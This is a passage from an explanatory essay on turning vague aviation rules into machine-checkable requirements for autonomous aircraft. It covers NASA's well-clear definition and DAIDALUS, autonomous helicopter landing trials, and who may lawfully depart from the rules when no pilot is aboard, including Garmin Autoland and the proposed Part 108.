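The other version uses a model checker with a clock, such as UPPAAL, and a fixed limit of, say, five seconds. A fixed limit suits this rule poorly because a fast jet cannot turn off the runway five seconds after touching down, while a light aircraft rolling slowly past an exit might need only two. The "next" version adapts to the aircraft, but it requires a definition of canLeave, which is difficult because whether an aircraft can take a tight exit at 40 knots depends on the aircraft and on how wet the surface is.

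The 2011 study left out rules that involve likelihood, expectation or the other pilot's intention. The weather rule, which the group formalised in 2014, also involves expectation, because it concerns visibility when the aircraft arrives. The formula expresses this as a belief that visibility at the destination is low and omits the time of arrival. A probabilistic model checker can represent likelihood, but it cannot determine how likely poor visibility has to be before the pilot must stay on the ground.

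Some requirements refer to what a pilot of a certain skill could do. Sogokon and colleagues consider these requirements "not presently amenable to formalisation".

### Why a program needs a number

The difficulty with a term like "danger of collision" can be set out as an argument:

1. The head-on rule applies only if there is danger of collision.
2. No measurement stated in the rules settles whether there is.
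3. A program works from measurements, so it needs a test that turns them into a yes or a no.
4. The test therefore contains a threshold that the rule does not.

The first premise is true of the head-on rule. It needs a small change for "all possible measures", because there the vague words describe the duty rather than the condition. The program still has to determine when it has done enough.

Training manuals, accident reports and court decisions can narrow the meaning of "danger of collision", and everyone would agree that two aircraft 100 feet apart and closing are in such danger. But these sources leave a wide range of cases in which competent pilots could disagree, and a program has to give an answer in those cases too.

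The argument holds for the whole aircraft, although it need not hold for the formula alone. The third premise may fail for a formula that keeps "danger of collision" as a single statement without numbers. The Liverpool group wrote their formula this way, but their sensor still used a numerical threshold, reporting any aircraft within 20,000 feet. A classifier trained on pilots' decisions would also have a boundary between danger and no danger, even if nobody had written it down.

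Formalising such rules may still be possible, but part of the work is making rules rather than translating them, because a different number would give the aircraft different duties. Sogokon and colleagues describe how researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, replaced the driver's duty of "reasonable care" with five rules of their own and defined the minimum safe distance between vehicles mathematically. Critics objected that the rules aim to keep the car from causing an accident, rather than to avoid accidents altogether. Both aims are reasonable readings of "reasonable care", and there is no mathematical way to choose between them.

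### When a cautious threshold causes the conflict

A designer doesn't need to find the exact boundary of a rule that only forbids getting close to something on the ground, because any threshold at least as cautious as a good pilot's will do. An aircraft that stays 700 feet away from every building also stays 500 feet away. The exact boundary does matter for "danger of collision" in the head-on rule, which triggers a manoeuvre, because an overly cautious threshold would trigger unnecessary manoeuvres, and these can be dangerous.

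Suppose the Executive's aircraft is flying north at 250 feet per second, or about 150 knots. Another aircraft is flying south at the same speed and height. It is 20,000 feet ahead, and its track is 3,000 feet to the right of the Executive's. If neither turns, they will pass right side to right side, 3,000 feet apart. A good pilot could reasonably conclude that there is no danger of collision and hold course.

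A more cautious designer treats any predicted miss of less than 4,000 feet as dangerous. The head-on rule now applies, so the Executive turns right, towards the other aircraft's track. If the other aircraft carries the same program, it turns right too. With instant turns, the results are:

| What the aircraft do | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Neither turns | 3,000 feet |
| Only the Executive turns, by 10.6 degrees | about 1,140 feet |
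| Both turn by 10.6 degrees | about 730 feet |
| Both turn by 8.5 degrees | 0 (collision) |

The Executive turned 10.6 degrees in the 500-foot experiment. The early warning made a safe encounter dangerous. A left turn of about 6 degrees by the Executive alone would have widened the gap to 4,000 feet, but the head-on rule forbids that turn once the program determines that the rule applies.

Raising the threshold can also make a program less likely to follow other rules. The law allows a pilot to break a rule to avoid "immediate danger", so a program that detects danger sooner would also treat rule-breaking as permitted more often. If a designer treats more encounters as "approximately" head-on, more aircraft will turn when the converging rule would have required them to hold course. A designer therefore has to consider the action that each threshold triggers when setting it.

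### The well-clear boundary

Aviation's main attempt to replace this kind of judgement with numbers has been to define "well clear". Under the right-of-way rules, a pilot who has to give way must not pass over, under or in front of the other aircraft unless well clear of it. The rules give no distance, so pilots judge it by eye. In *Well Clear*, Ott (2014) studied how general aviation and commercial pilots perceive this boundary, and whether it shifts when one of the aircraft is unmanned.

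A remote pilot cannot look out of the window for other aircraft, so unmanned aircraft need another way to "sense and avoid" them. A workshop sponsored by the US regulator defined this as the capability to remain well clear of other traffic and avoid collisions with it. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues point out in *A Family of Well-Clear Boundary Models for the Integration of UAS* that this makes a rigorous definition of "well clear" fundamental. They based their models on the logic for deciding when to issue a resolution advisory in TCAS II, a version of the collision-avoidance system involved at Überlingen.

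RTCA, an American standards organisation, adopted a definition of this type in its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365. NASA describes the core idea in its software documentation: two aircraft are well clear if certain distances and times stay outside set thresholds. For aircraft en route, the definition combines three measures:

- **Modified tau** is an estimate, in seconds, of how soon the aircraft will be dangerously close. The threshold is 35 seconds.
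- **Horizontal miss distance** is how far apart the aircraft will be, seen from above, at their closest point if both continue in a straight line at a constant speed. The threshold is 4,000 feet.
- **Vertical separation** is the current difference in height. The threshold is 450 feet.

The aircraft stop being well clear when all three measures are at or below their thresholds. Aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally and 450 feet vertically are not well clear, whatever their speeds. Later editions of the standard add other boundaries, such as those for traffic near airports.

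The simplest way to estimate the time left is to divide the distance by the closing speed. The trouble is that the answer can be reassuringly large when two aircraft are close together but closing slowly. Modified tau corrects this by reaching zero at a chosen distance instead of at the point of collision:

τmod = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

Here r is the current horizontal distance, c is the rate at which it is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. Suppose two aircraft are 12,000 feet apart and closing at 500 feet per second. Then:

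τmod = (12,000² − 4,000²) / (12,000 × 500) = 128,000,000 / 6,000,000 ≈ 21 seconds

If the aircraft are flying directly at each other, they will be 4,000 feet apart in 16 seconds and collide in 24. Modified tau falls between these two values, so it doesn't give the exact time to either event.

Whether they are well clear also depends on the other two measures. The first three encounters below have the same distance and closing speed as the example. In the fourth, one aircraft is overtaking another from 4,300 feet behind, closing at 20 feet per second.

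| Encounter | Distance divided by closing speed | Modified tau | Horizontal miss distance | Vertical separation | Well clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on at nearly the same height | 24 seconds | 21 seconds | 0 | 200 feet | No |
| Passing to one side | 24 seconds | 21 seconds | 5,000 feet | 200 feet | Yes |
| Passing above | 24 seconds | 21 seconds | 0 | 600 feet | Yes |
| Slow overtaking | 215 seconds | 29 seconds | 0 | 0 | No |

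The slow overtaking shows why the correction is useful, since simple division suggests that the pilot has more than three and a half minutes.

The third encounter depends on the other aircraft staying 600 feet higher. If it is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, it will lose those 600 feet in 24 seconds, just as the aircraft meet. Under the definition, the two stay well clear for another 6 seconds, until the vertical separation falls to 450 feet. A pilot or program that waited for the boundary would have 18 seconds left before the aircraft met. The definition therefore has to be used with software that predicts when the aircraft will cross the boundary.

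This standard is much stricter than the one in the Liverpool 500-foot experiment. The simulated aircraft there passed 820 feet from the intruder, which satisfies the 500-foot property but is well inside the 4,000-foot threshold if the two were at about the same height. Sensor range would also be a problem. In a head-on encounter at 500 feet per second, modified tau falls to 35 seconds when the aircraft are about 18,400 feet apart, so a sensor that detects traffic at 20,000 feet would leave the Executive about 3 seconds to act before it lost well clear.

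### What NASA proved

The NASA researchers did more than write down a formula. They asked what any sensible definition of "well clear" should satisfy, and proved three properties for a family of definitions in PVS, a tool in which people build mathematical proofs and a computer checks the steps. A NASA presentation lists them:

- **Inclusion.** With suitable thresholds, the zone in which aircraft are not well clear is larger than the zone in which TCAS reacts. A remote pilot can then deal with most traffic before TCAS tells another crew to climb or descend.
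- **Symmetry.** Both aircraft reach the same answer about whether they are well clear.
- **Local convexity.** If neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one continuous period in which they are not well clear. Without this property, an alert could stop and start again although nobody had changed course.

An expert panel on sense and avoid accepted these as necessary conditions for any definition, and they helped the panel discard two of the three definitions it was considering. This is a good use of formal methods on a vague term, because the proofs could show that a definition would give strange results whatever distance was chosen, even though they could not determine the right distance.

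Mathematical symmetry assumes that both aircraft use the same position and speed data. If one sensor puts the predicted miss at 3,900 feet and the other at 4,100, the two programs will give different answers. Upchurch, Munoz and colleagues also studied how the models relate to one another and used statistical methods to quantify some of the models' properties.

The researchers then built software around the definition. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues present it in *DAIDALUS* as a reference implementation, which other developers can use as a model for their own systems. According to NASA, it has three parts:

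- The detection logic determines whether two aircraft are well clear now, and computes when they will stop being so if neither manoeuvres.
- The guidance logic computes "bands", which are ranges of manoeuvres for staying well clear.
- The alerting logic assigns a threat level to the traffic.

This kind of detection handles the descending aircraft in the example because it can report the loss of well clear 6 seconds ahead. If an aircraft can no longer stay well clear, DAIDALUS computes recovery bands, which NASA describes as showing how to become well clear again in good time, given what the aircraft can do. The bands also protect a minimum separation that the user chooses. The alert levels, in increasing order of seriousness, are preventive, corrective and warning.

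The team specified the algorithms mathematically and used PVS to verify that they compute what the specification requires. The team also checked the software against the mathematical models.

The proofs assume that each aircraft keeps flying in a straight line. If the other aircraft turns, the detection logic has to recalculate from its new course. The proofs also assume accurate positions, which real sensors do not always supply. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle's *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* adds a way to allow for sensor errors and lets the software change the boundary it uses.

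### Where the numbers came from

A proof about DAIDALUS would be equally valid with 3,000 feet in place of 4,000, so the thresholds needed a separate justification. Researchers treated "well clear" as a separation standard, like the minimum distances that controllers keep between airliners. They chose an acceptable risk of collision, then simulated large numbers of flights using models of how aircraft encounter each other, and looked for a boundary that kept the risk at that level. Researchers also simulated planned unmanned missions in traffic reconstructed from air defence radar records, to find out where aircraft would cross each proposed boundary and when a remote pilot would need an alert.

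The choice of boundary depended on more than safety. In the United States, aircraft flying by sight often cruise 500 feet above or below those flying on instruments. A vertical threshold of 450 feet excludes these routine passes, whereas one of 550 feet would count many of them as violations. Researchers later compared four candidate boundaries for aircraft that do not transmit their position. All four were comparably safe, but the one without a time threshold produced the best pattern of alerts.

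A pilot judges whether a particular aircraft is a threat, while the thresholds keep the average risk acceptable over many encounters. Good thresholds can therefore still produce an odd result in a particular case. For instance, the two aircraft that were going to pass 3,000 feet apart would stop being well clear shortly before they passed, although a pilot might see no reason to act.

The case for using the numbers anyway is strong, because everyone can read, test and apply them in the same way, and a regulator can change them if they cause too many alerts or too little separation. But they define only "well clear", not "danger of collision", which presumably begins closer in, or "all possible measures".

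### Who gives way

The definition also doesn't determine which aircraft should move. It is symmetric, so both aircraft get the same answer, whereas the converging rule gives them different duties. NASA's list of the algorithms in DAIDALUS covers detection, guidance and alerting, but not right of way. A drone could therefore use DAIDALUS to find a turn that keeps it well clear but is in the wrong direction under the rules. In the encounter with the 3,000-foot gap, the small left turn would restore the 4,000-foot miss distance, but the head-on rule would forbid it if that rule applied.

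A formal model of right of way would need a statement such as givesWay(A, B), true if aircraft A must give way to aircraft B. For converging aircraft, a basic requirement would be:

□(converging ⇒ (givesWay(A, B) ⇔ ¬givesWay(B, A)))

where ⇔ means "exactly when". One of the two must give way, and never both or neither. The head-on rule needs a separate formula, because it requires both to turn. (These formulas are illustrations and do not come from the NASA work.)

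The model would then need an angle to separate "approximately head-on" from "converging". Two programs using the same angle could still classify the same encounter differently near the boundary because of small sensor errors. This would often be harmless, because if the aircraft that has the other on its right turns right, the two move apart whether the second aircraft holds its course or also turns right. The choice of angle matters more if the aircraft giving way slows down or climbs instead, because the other pilot may not expect it.

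### Choosing a place to land

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu call the rules on separation from traffic "black and white" and contrast them with harder tasks that need a pilot's judgement, such as landing a helicopter on unprepared ground. The contrast is fair now, but the separation rules for unmanned aircraft became black and white only after researchers and standards bodies had chosen numerical limits.

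Costello, Jewell and Xu, in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, examined how well a program could do the landing task. Aurora Flight Sciences had developed the program for the US Office of Naval Research and installed it on a UH-1 helicopter. The program used a laser scanner to build a three-dimensional picture of the ground, chose a landing spot, and landed without help. A qualified pilot stayed on board to monitor its decisions and take over if necessary.

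Navy and Marine Corps helicopter pilots use a checklist called SWEEP for this task: size and slope of the site, wind, elevation, escape route and engine power. The program covered part of this list and replaced the pilot's judgement with numbers. It required 20 metres between the landing point and any obstacle, and a slope of less than 3 degrees, which is half the helicopter's limit. It also treated anything 11 inches high as an obstacle.

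Costello and colleagues divided the flights into developmental and operational tests, following the US military's practice for new aircraft. In developmental tests, a team sets up conditions to check whether a system meets its contract. In operational tests, people use the system in something like a real mission.

| | Developmental | Operational |
|---|---|---|
| When and where | December 2017 to January 2018, Quantico, Virginia | April to May 2018, Twentynine Palms, California |
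| Flights | 6 | 15 |
| Landings without the pilot's help | 33 | 46 |
| Obstacles | Cases placed by the test team, and a golf cart | Whatever was on the ground |
| Standard | The contract's requirements | The safety pilot's opinion |
| Verdict | Ready for operational tests | Not suitable for the mission |

The program did well at Quantico. When someone drove a golf cart into the landing area during an approach, it abandoned the landing and flew its escape route. Its main weakness was that it stopped searching once it had found an acceptable spot, even if a better one was nearby. On one flight, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both met every requirement, but the pilot took over and landed somewhere else.

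At Twentynine Palms, the program had to deliver supplies to Marines in the desert. Dust had been one of the team's main worries, but the program landed successfully in a cloud that hid the ground from the pilot. It had more trouble with desert plants. On the first flight, it accepted only two of the four sites it examined, and the pilot thought he could have landed at one it rejected. On a later flight, Marines urgently needed water, but the program could not find a clear enough spot among the bushes, so the pilot landed by hand. A trained pilot would have known that the wind from the rotor would blow aside some of the small shrubs and tumbleweeds.

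On another flight, the Marines had laid out sandbags to show the pilot where to land. The program detected them as obstacles and chose a different spot. Changing the obstacle threshold would not have solved this properly, because the program measured the sandbags correctly but could not recognise them as a signal.

Costello and colleagues report that none of the program's decisions would have been unsafe. The program was unsuitable because its large safety margins ruled out places where the helicopter could have landed. This is another problem with the reply that any sufficiently cautious threshold is good enough. A pilot who refuses every difficult landing is safe but cannot do the job, and in this case refusing to land could have left people without water.

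The results come from one program in 2017 and 2018, which its makers had built only as a demonstration. Better software could remove some of the faults, for example by comparing several acceptable spots or learning to recognise markers. The operational standard was also subjective, because the researchers compared the program with the opinion of one test pilot, who flew every mission. However, a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions. Senior officers who approve helicopter commanders for the Navy reviewed the results, and all agreed that the program did not meet their standard.

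In their companion paper, Costello and Xu tried to put more of the pilot's task into a specification. They interviewed officers who approve helicopter commanders, followed junior pilots through their training, and turned the SWEEP checklist into requirements that they examined in PVS. The program could choose any landing spot as long as it stayed within the limits, and had to revert to a predetermined action if it reached a limit. Four senior naval officers agreed that the resulting procedure adequately modelled a qualified pilot's behaviour in this task, provided its assumptions were valid. Costello and Xu acknowledge that those assumptions contain judgement calls a qualified pilot would have to make during the landing.

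## Who may decide to break a rule when no pilot is aboard

In the helicopter tests, a qualified pilot sat in the cockpit and could overrule the program. When nobody is on board, someone or something else has to make that decision. The departure clauses do not provide for this because they rely on a pilot in command.

Under these clauses, the pilot in command decides in the air whether danger justifies breaking a rule, and answers to the authorities for that decision afterwards. Without a pilot on board, these two jobs can fall to different people, or the decision can fall to a program, which cannot be held accountable. Regulators, researchers and manufacturers have come up with four arrangements.

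| Who decides | When | Who can answer for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A remote pilot | During the encounter | The remote pilot |
| Software, within limits that someone has verified | During the encounter | Not settled |
| The designer of an emergency system | Years before the flight | The manufacturer, and any pilot who leaves the system on |
| The regulator, by rewriting the rules for drones | Before the flight | Mainly the company that operates the drone |

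### A remote pilot on the ground

ICAO's 2011 guidance, which called a remote pilot essential for unmanned aircraft flying near other civil traffic, keeps both jobs with one person. The law hardly needs to change under this approach, and the American rules for small drones already follow it. Under eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, the remote pilot in command may deviate from any of those rules "to the extent necessary" to meet an emergency that requires immediate action. The clause for crewed aircraft is almost the same. A remote pilot can also recognise dangers that no designer listed, and an authority can question the pilot later.

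The difficulty is that the data link can be slow or fail. In the earlier head-on encounter, where the other aircraft rolls left and the lawful right turn leads to a collision, the outcome depends on what the unmanned aircraft does while it waits for its pilot:

| What the unmanned aircraft does | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| Turns left immediately | 0.83 nautical miles |
| Flies straight on for 10 seconds, then turns left on the pilot's command | 0.54 nautical miles |
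| Turns right for 10 seconds, then turns left on the pilot's command | about 0.25 nautical miles |
| Turns right and never hears from the pilot | 0 (collision) |

A remote pilot who takes ten seconds to notice the danger and send a command still leaves a reasonable margin, as long as the aircraft flies straight on in the meantime. But the head-on rule requires a turn, so the software would have to break the rule to give the pilot time to decide whether to break it. If the software obeys the rule until it hears from the pilot, a failed link ends in a collision.

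The PACT scale of autonomy helps show whether the human or the system makes a decision. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe it as widely used in aerospace. It runs from 0, where a human does the whole task, to 5, where the system acts on its own. At level 4, the system chooses an action. It then carries the action out if the human approves (4a) or unless the human disapproves (4b).

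While the link works, the remote pilot can stop a bad manoeuvre at both level 4a and level 4b. When the link fails, the lack of a reply counts as refusal at level 4a and as consent at level 4b. In the head-on encounter, a 4a aircraft could then propose the left turn but not make it, while a 4b aircraft would make the turn without any human having agreed to it. The law could still hold the remote pilot responsible, even though software made the choice when the pilot had no way to intervene.

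An operator can reduce the problem by deciding before the flight what the aircraft should do if the link fails, as in the contingency plan for the drone agent built by Neogi and colleagues. This is sensible and may be enough for a drone that only has to fly home. However, it moves the decision from the remote pilot to the plan's writer, who could not see the other aircraft either.

### Software that decides within verified limits

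In their 2020 certification framework, Fisher and colleagues let the software decide whether to break a rule. They divide an autonomous system into three layers and use aviation to illustrate each.

| Layer | What it does | Example | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control that responds to the surroundings | Autopilot | Theorem proving, or model checking of a simplified or hybrid model |
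| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | Rules of the Air | Model checking and theorem proving |
| Principles | Applies general principles, often ranked, in unusual situations | Airmanship | Mostly model checking of the decision-making program itself |

Only the principles layer can decide to break a rule. In the head-on encounter, the rules layer would call for a right turn. The principles layer would rank avoiding a collision above obeying the rule and choose the left turn. The reactions layer would then bank the aircraft.

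Separating rule-following from rule-breaking makes the software easier to check. Most of a flight involves only ordinary rules, and developers can check that the software obeys them much as the Liverpool group did, without writing every possible danger into every formula. They can then examine the rule-breaking part separately, where a mistake would be most serious.

The framework also calls for examining why a system acted as well as what it did. A car may exceed the speed limit because it has stored the wrong limit, or because it believes speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. An observer at the roadside could not tell which. If the principles layer is a rational agent, an investigator can find the belief that led to the speeding, and a model checker can test in advance whether the program would ever speed for a bad reason.

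In one of the paper's examples, a failing drone can either cross a geofence (a virtual boundary) into a closed, unpopulated area, or stay inside it and crash among people. A competent remote operator would tell air traffic control that the drone is about to cross, and then cross. If the program's principles layer lists its priorities explicitly, a developer can verify that it puts people's safety above the boundary. Otherwise, the developer has to test the program in scenarios that force such choices.

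The warning to air traffic control could have its own formula. As an illustration (it is not in the paper), one could write:

□(A crossGeofence ⇒ B warned(atc))

Whenever the program's latest action is to cross the boundary, it must believe that it has warned air traffic control. The 2011 left-turn formulas did not require this.

The trigger for the principles layer is less clear. Fisher and colleagues describe the layer as handling exceptional or unanticipated situations for which there are no prescribed regulations. The head-on encounter does not fit that description, because the head-on rule applies and prescribes a definite manoeuvre, which causes a collision. If the principles layer started only when the rules layer produced no answer, it would never start here. To prevent the collision, it would have to check each lawful manoeuvre for danger before the aircraft made it, which the ranking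 agent of Dennis and colleagues did not do.

The paper raises three questions: when the system should override the rules, how it can identify those situations, and how it should decide what to do instead. It goes furthest on the last, suggesting that developers rank outcomes by how bad they are. A drone that must crash should aim for a pile of rubbish at the kerb instead of the car parked next to it, and harm to a person should count for more than any damage to property. Identifying the situations is harder, and the paper has no general method for doing so.

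Fisher and colleagues suggest looking at how authorities license people who do the same job and turning what examiners assess into requirements for the software. This works well for knowledge of the regulations, which a developer can test in scenarios, but less well for knowing when to depart from them, because that depends on abilities examiners take for granted. They don't test whether a pilot wants to survive, would find a strange vibration worrying, or would notice that a wing had come off. In one case the paper mentions, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. A program that dealt with each alert separately might have missed their common cause.

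The framework could also help identify a program that breaks rules too readily. An automated air traffic control system can keep the airspace free of conflict by grounding every aircraft, so Fisher and colleagues want specifications to include how much traffic the system must handle. A specification for rule-breaking could similarly include how often a well-flown aircraft should need to break a rule. Suppose that crewed aircraft on similar flights broke a rule once in 10,000 hours, and the software did so once a week. The regulator would have good reason to suspect that the software's beliefs about danger were wrong, even if each decision to break a rule followed correctly from them.

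This arrangement determines who decides to break a rule, but the paper expressly leaves out the legal responsibilities of designers, producers, owners and operators. The law may also give the software less freedom than the framework assumes. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that saving one person does not justify endangering another. A principles layer for cars in Germany therefore could not lawfully have chosen to speed, however well its developers had verified it.

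To approve such a program, a regulator would also have to work differently. Current certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can fully identify in advance and that will not change during the system's life. The departure clause exists because no such list is complete. Even after approving the program's priorities and seeing it pass many tests, a regulator would still be accepting some risk from situations nobody had thought of. The same is true of licensing a human pilot, although the regulator can then draw on long experience of how pilots behave.

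### Checking the limits during the flight

Verified limits may no longer apply if a sensor deteriorates or the aircraft meets conditions that its developers did not expect. In their 2018 paper, Fisher and colleagues proposed that an autonomous system should check for itself whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it. They call this self-certification, although they do not expect the system to renew its own certificate.

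To do this, the system would need a safety model and a self model. The safety model, which developers extract from the evidence they gave the regulator, contains the assumptions that must hold for the system to be acceptably safe. The self model describes the system's components and how they should behave. The program compares both models with what is happening.

For example, the self model might specify that a sensor sends 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to 10, the program can conclude that the sensor has malfunctioned. Two aircraft closing at 500 feet per second would come 50 feet closer between updates instead of 25, which hardly matters in itself, but a sensor that has slowed down may have other faults. The program could notify the operator, change the mission, ignore the sensor or rely on others. A sensor that sends wrong data at the right rate is harder to catch, because the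 self model must also describe what plausible data look like.

Such a check would fill a gap in the Liverpool results, which assume that the sensors work. It would also limit the principles layer's authority, since the program could lose its permission to break rules once it detected that its evidence was unreliable.

An aircraft is most likely to leave its certified bounds in an emergency. If the program then lost its permission to break rules, it would have to follow them literally in the situations where they are most likely to be wrong, but if it kept that permission, nobody would have verified its decisions. A factory robot can often avoid this choice by stopping. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it lands, and an unplanned landing may itself require breaking a rule or a clearance. Fisher and colleagues leave the question of how to bring a system back within its bounds for later,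 so their proposal is better at detecting that the program should no longer be trusted than at finding someone to take over.

### An emergency system that lands by itself

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, handles this by always landing. Its designers decided in advance which conditions activate it and what it does next. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a pilot or passenger can activate it with a button, or it can engage automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. It then selects an airport, broadcasts its intentions on the emergency frequency and a local one, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

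The case for deciding in advance is strong when the pilot is unconscious, because nobody on board can exercise discretion and a simple plan that others can predict is much better than none. The designers also had years to consider the plan, far longer than the seconds a pilot may have.

On 20 December 2025, the Autoland system landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin called this the first use of Autoland in an emergency (Sweeney and Ali, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*). However, two pilots were on board, both conscious, and there were no passengers.

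The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, described the flight to AIN. The aircraft had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system chose an airport and flew there. The pilots could have taken over but left the system on, monitored it, and stood ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned. The operator said they left it on because the aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and the emergency functions were all-or-nothing.

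Buffalo River Aviation described this as a use of the pilots' emergency authority under section 91.3, the American regulation that contains the departure clause. Pilots normally need that authority to depart from the rules or a clearance, but here they used it to justify leaving a machine's decision in place. They still had the final say, so the flight does not show who would have held the discretion without them.

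In their statements, the operator, Garmin and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) do not identify any rule that the aircraft broke. The tower controller, unsure whether anyone could hear him, cleared the King Air to land on any runway. The earlier descent may well have departed from the altitude that controllers had assigned, but this is only an inference from the fact that the aircraft was climbing when the system took over. Such a descent is a normal response to a loss of pressure, with or without Autoland.

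People on the ground and in other aircraft did much of the work of keeping the flight safe. The controller told another pilot to make a full-stop landing, and later told a pilot to hold because the airport was closed and he did not know when it would reopen. Autoland depends on everyone else making room. That is reasonable for a rare emergency, but it would not suit a fleet of unmanned aircraft that used it whenever something unexpected happened.

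The flight also exposed a weakness in deciding in advance. The designers had a good reason to let a loss of pressure start Autoland, since it can make a crew unconscious, but the system broadcast "pilot incapacitation" when neither pilot was incapacitated. Accounts of the radio traffic are hard to reconcile. The FAA stated that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that it was unclear why the crew had made no radio calls of their own. A pilot nearby told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure. The operator said that the crew tried to communicate as far as the system allowed.

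The false message seems to have done no harm, since controllers would have cleared the way for either emergency. In another case it might, because a controller who believes that nobody is flying the aircraft will not offer its crew a better runway or ask what they need. Because the design was all-or-nothing, the pilots could not keep the automatic landing and correct the rest.

One landing is weak evidence of reliability, especially with two pilots watching, although the company group whose performance centre installed the system called this level of autonomy "operational and proven". The landing better supports the narrower claim that a plan fixed in advance can handle a real emergency that differs somewhat from the one described in its message.

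If both pilots had been unconscious, nobody could have used the departure clause. The pilot in command would still have had the legal authority but could not have exercised it, and a passenger does not become a pilot by pressing a button. It is hard to imagine a regulator objecting to the landing in that case. But on a cargo aircraft that never has a pilot, nobody could use the clause on any flight, and the regulator could not treat that as a rare misfortune.

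### Rules written for drones

Regulators can also change the ordinary rules so that software needs to break them less often. The United States proposed this in August 2025 with Part 108, a set of regulations for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The regulations, which the Department of Transportation describes as performance-based, would cover the design and operation of drones flying at or below 400 feet for purposes such as delivering packages, spraying crops and surveying land.

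In a January 2026 notice, the FAA explained that drones operating under its proposed Part 108 would have presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft, with some exceptions. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* lists which crewed aircraft the drones would have to yield to, and where. The most important exception is for aircraft that broadcast their position electronically, usually through ADS-B. A drone can receive such a broadcast far more easily than it can spot a small aeroplane against the ground, so its software can carry out the duty to yield.

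The pilot of an aircraft without a transmitter has the harder task. A drone 2 metres wide, seen from a nautical mile away, looks about an eighth as wide as the full moon. A crop sprayer flying at 120 knots covers that distance in 30 seconds, and its pilot also has to watch for wires and trees. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents these pilots, argued in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude.

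The objection is serious because right of way alone does not prevent a collision. Under the Rules of the Air, a pilot who has right of way must still act if the other aircraft fails to give way. A drone that cannot detect aircraft without transmitters could not respond to one that failed to give way, whatever its rules required and whoever had the authority to break them. Giving the drone priority simplifies its decision only by relying on the other pilot to see it.

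Right of way became the most disputed part of the proposal. DroneXL (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 3,100 comments concerned it, and that the government missed the 1 February 2026 deadline set by a presidential order. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that the FAA reopened the comment period in January on right of way, ADS-B and detect-and-avoid provisions, and sent a draft of the final rule for White House review in July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the draft was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before a deadline set by law. The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal.

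The proposal would not require a pilot's certificate. According to NAAA, each operator would instead have to fill two roles. An operations supervisor would answer for the safety of the operation as a whole, while a qualified flight coordinator would oversee individual aircraft in flight. Commercial UAV News describes this as a shift from certifying individuals to holding the company accountable, with the flight coordinator replacing or supplementing the remote pilot in command.

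It is less clear how much a flight coordinator could do in an emergency. The Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the role to a traditional pilot in command's, but adds that coordinators may monitor several drones at once and that "simplified user interaction" limits their access to the aircraft. A coordinator might see a drone heading toward a hazard but have no control for turning it.

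Under the proposal, a company may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). The safe number depends on whether emergencies happen one at a time. If a thunderstorm reaches ten drones together and each needs 30 seconds of the coordinator's attention, the last one waits four and a half minutes. A limit based on one failing drone would be far too high for such a storm.

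A clause allowing these flights to depart from the rules could not copy the one for small drones, which gives that permission to the remote pilot in command. Giving it to the flight coordinator would let the person watching the flight decide, but that person may have too many aircraft to watch and too few controls. The operations supervisor is responsible for safety but may not be watching the flight. The company can pay a fine or change its procedures, but it cannot see the other aircraft. The software may be the only one of these that can act in time.

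One possible clause would let the software depart from a rule under conditions set by the company and approved by the regulator, and would require the company to file the report. This would split the pilot in command's two jobs but assign each one clearly. For the report to be useful, the company would have to find out what information about the danger the software had acted on and which lawful alternatives it had rejected. A program like the Executive could supply this from its stored beliefs, but with a neural network the company might be able to report only what the drone did, such as turning left.
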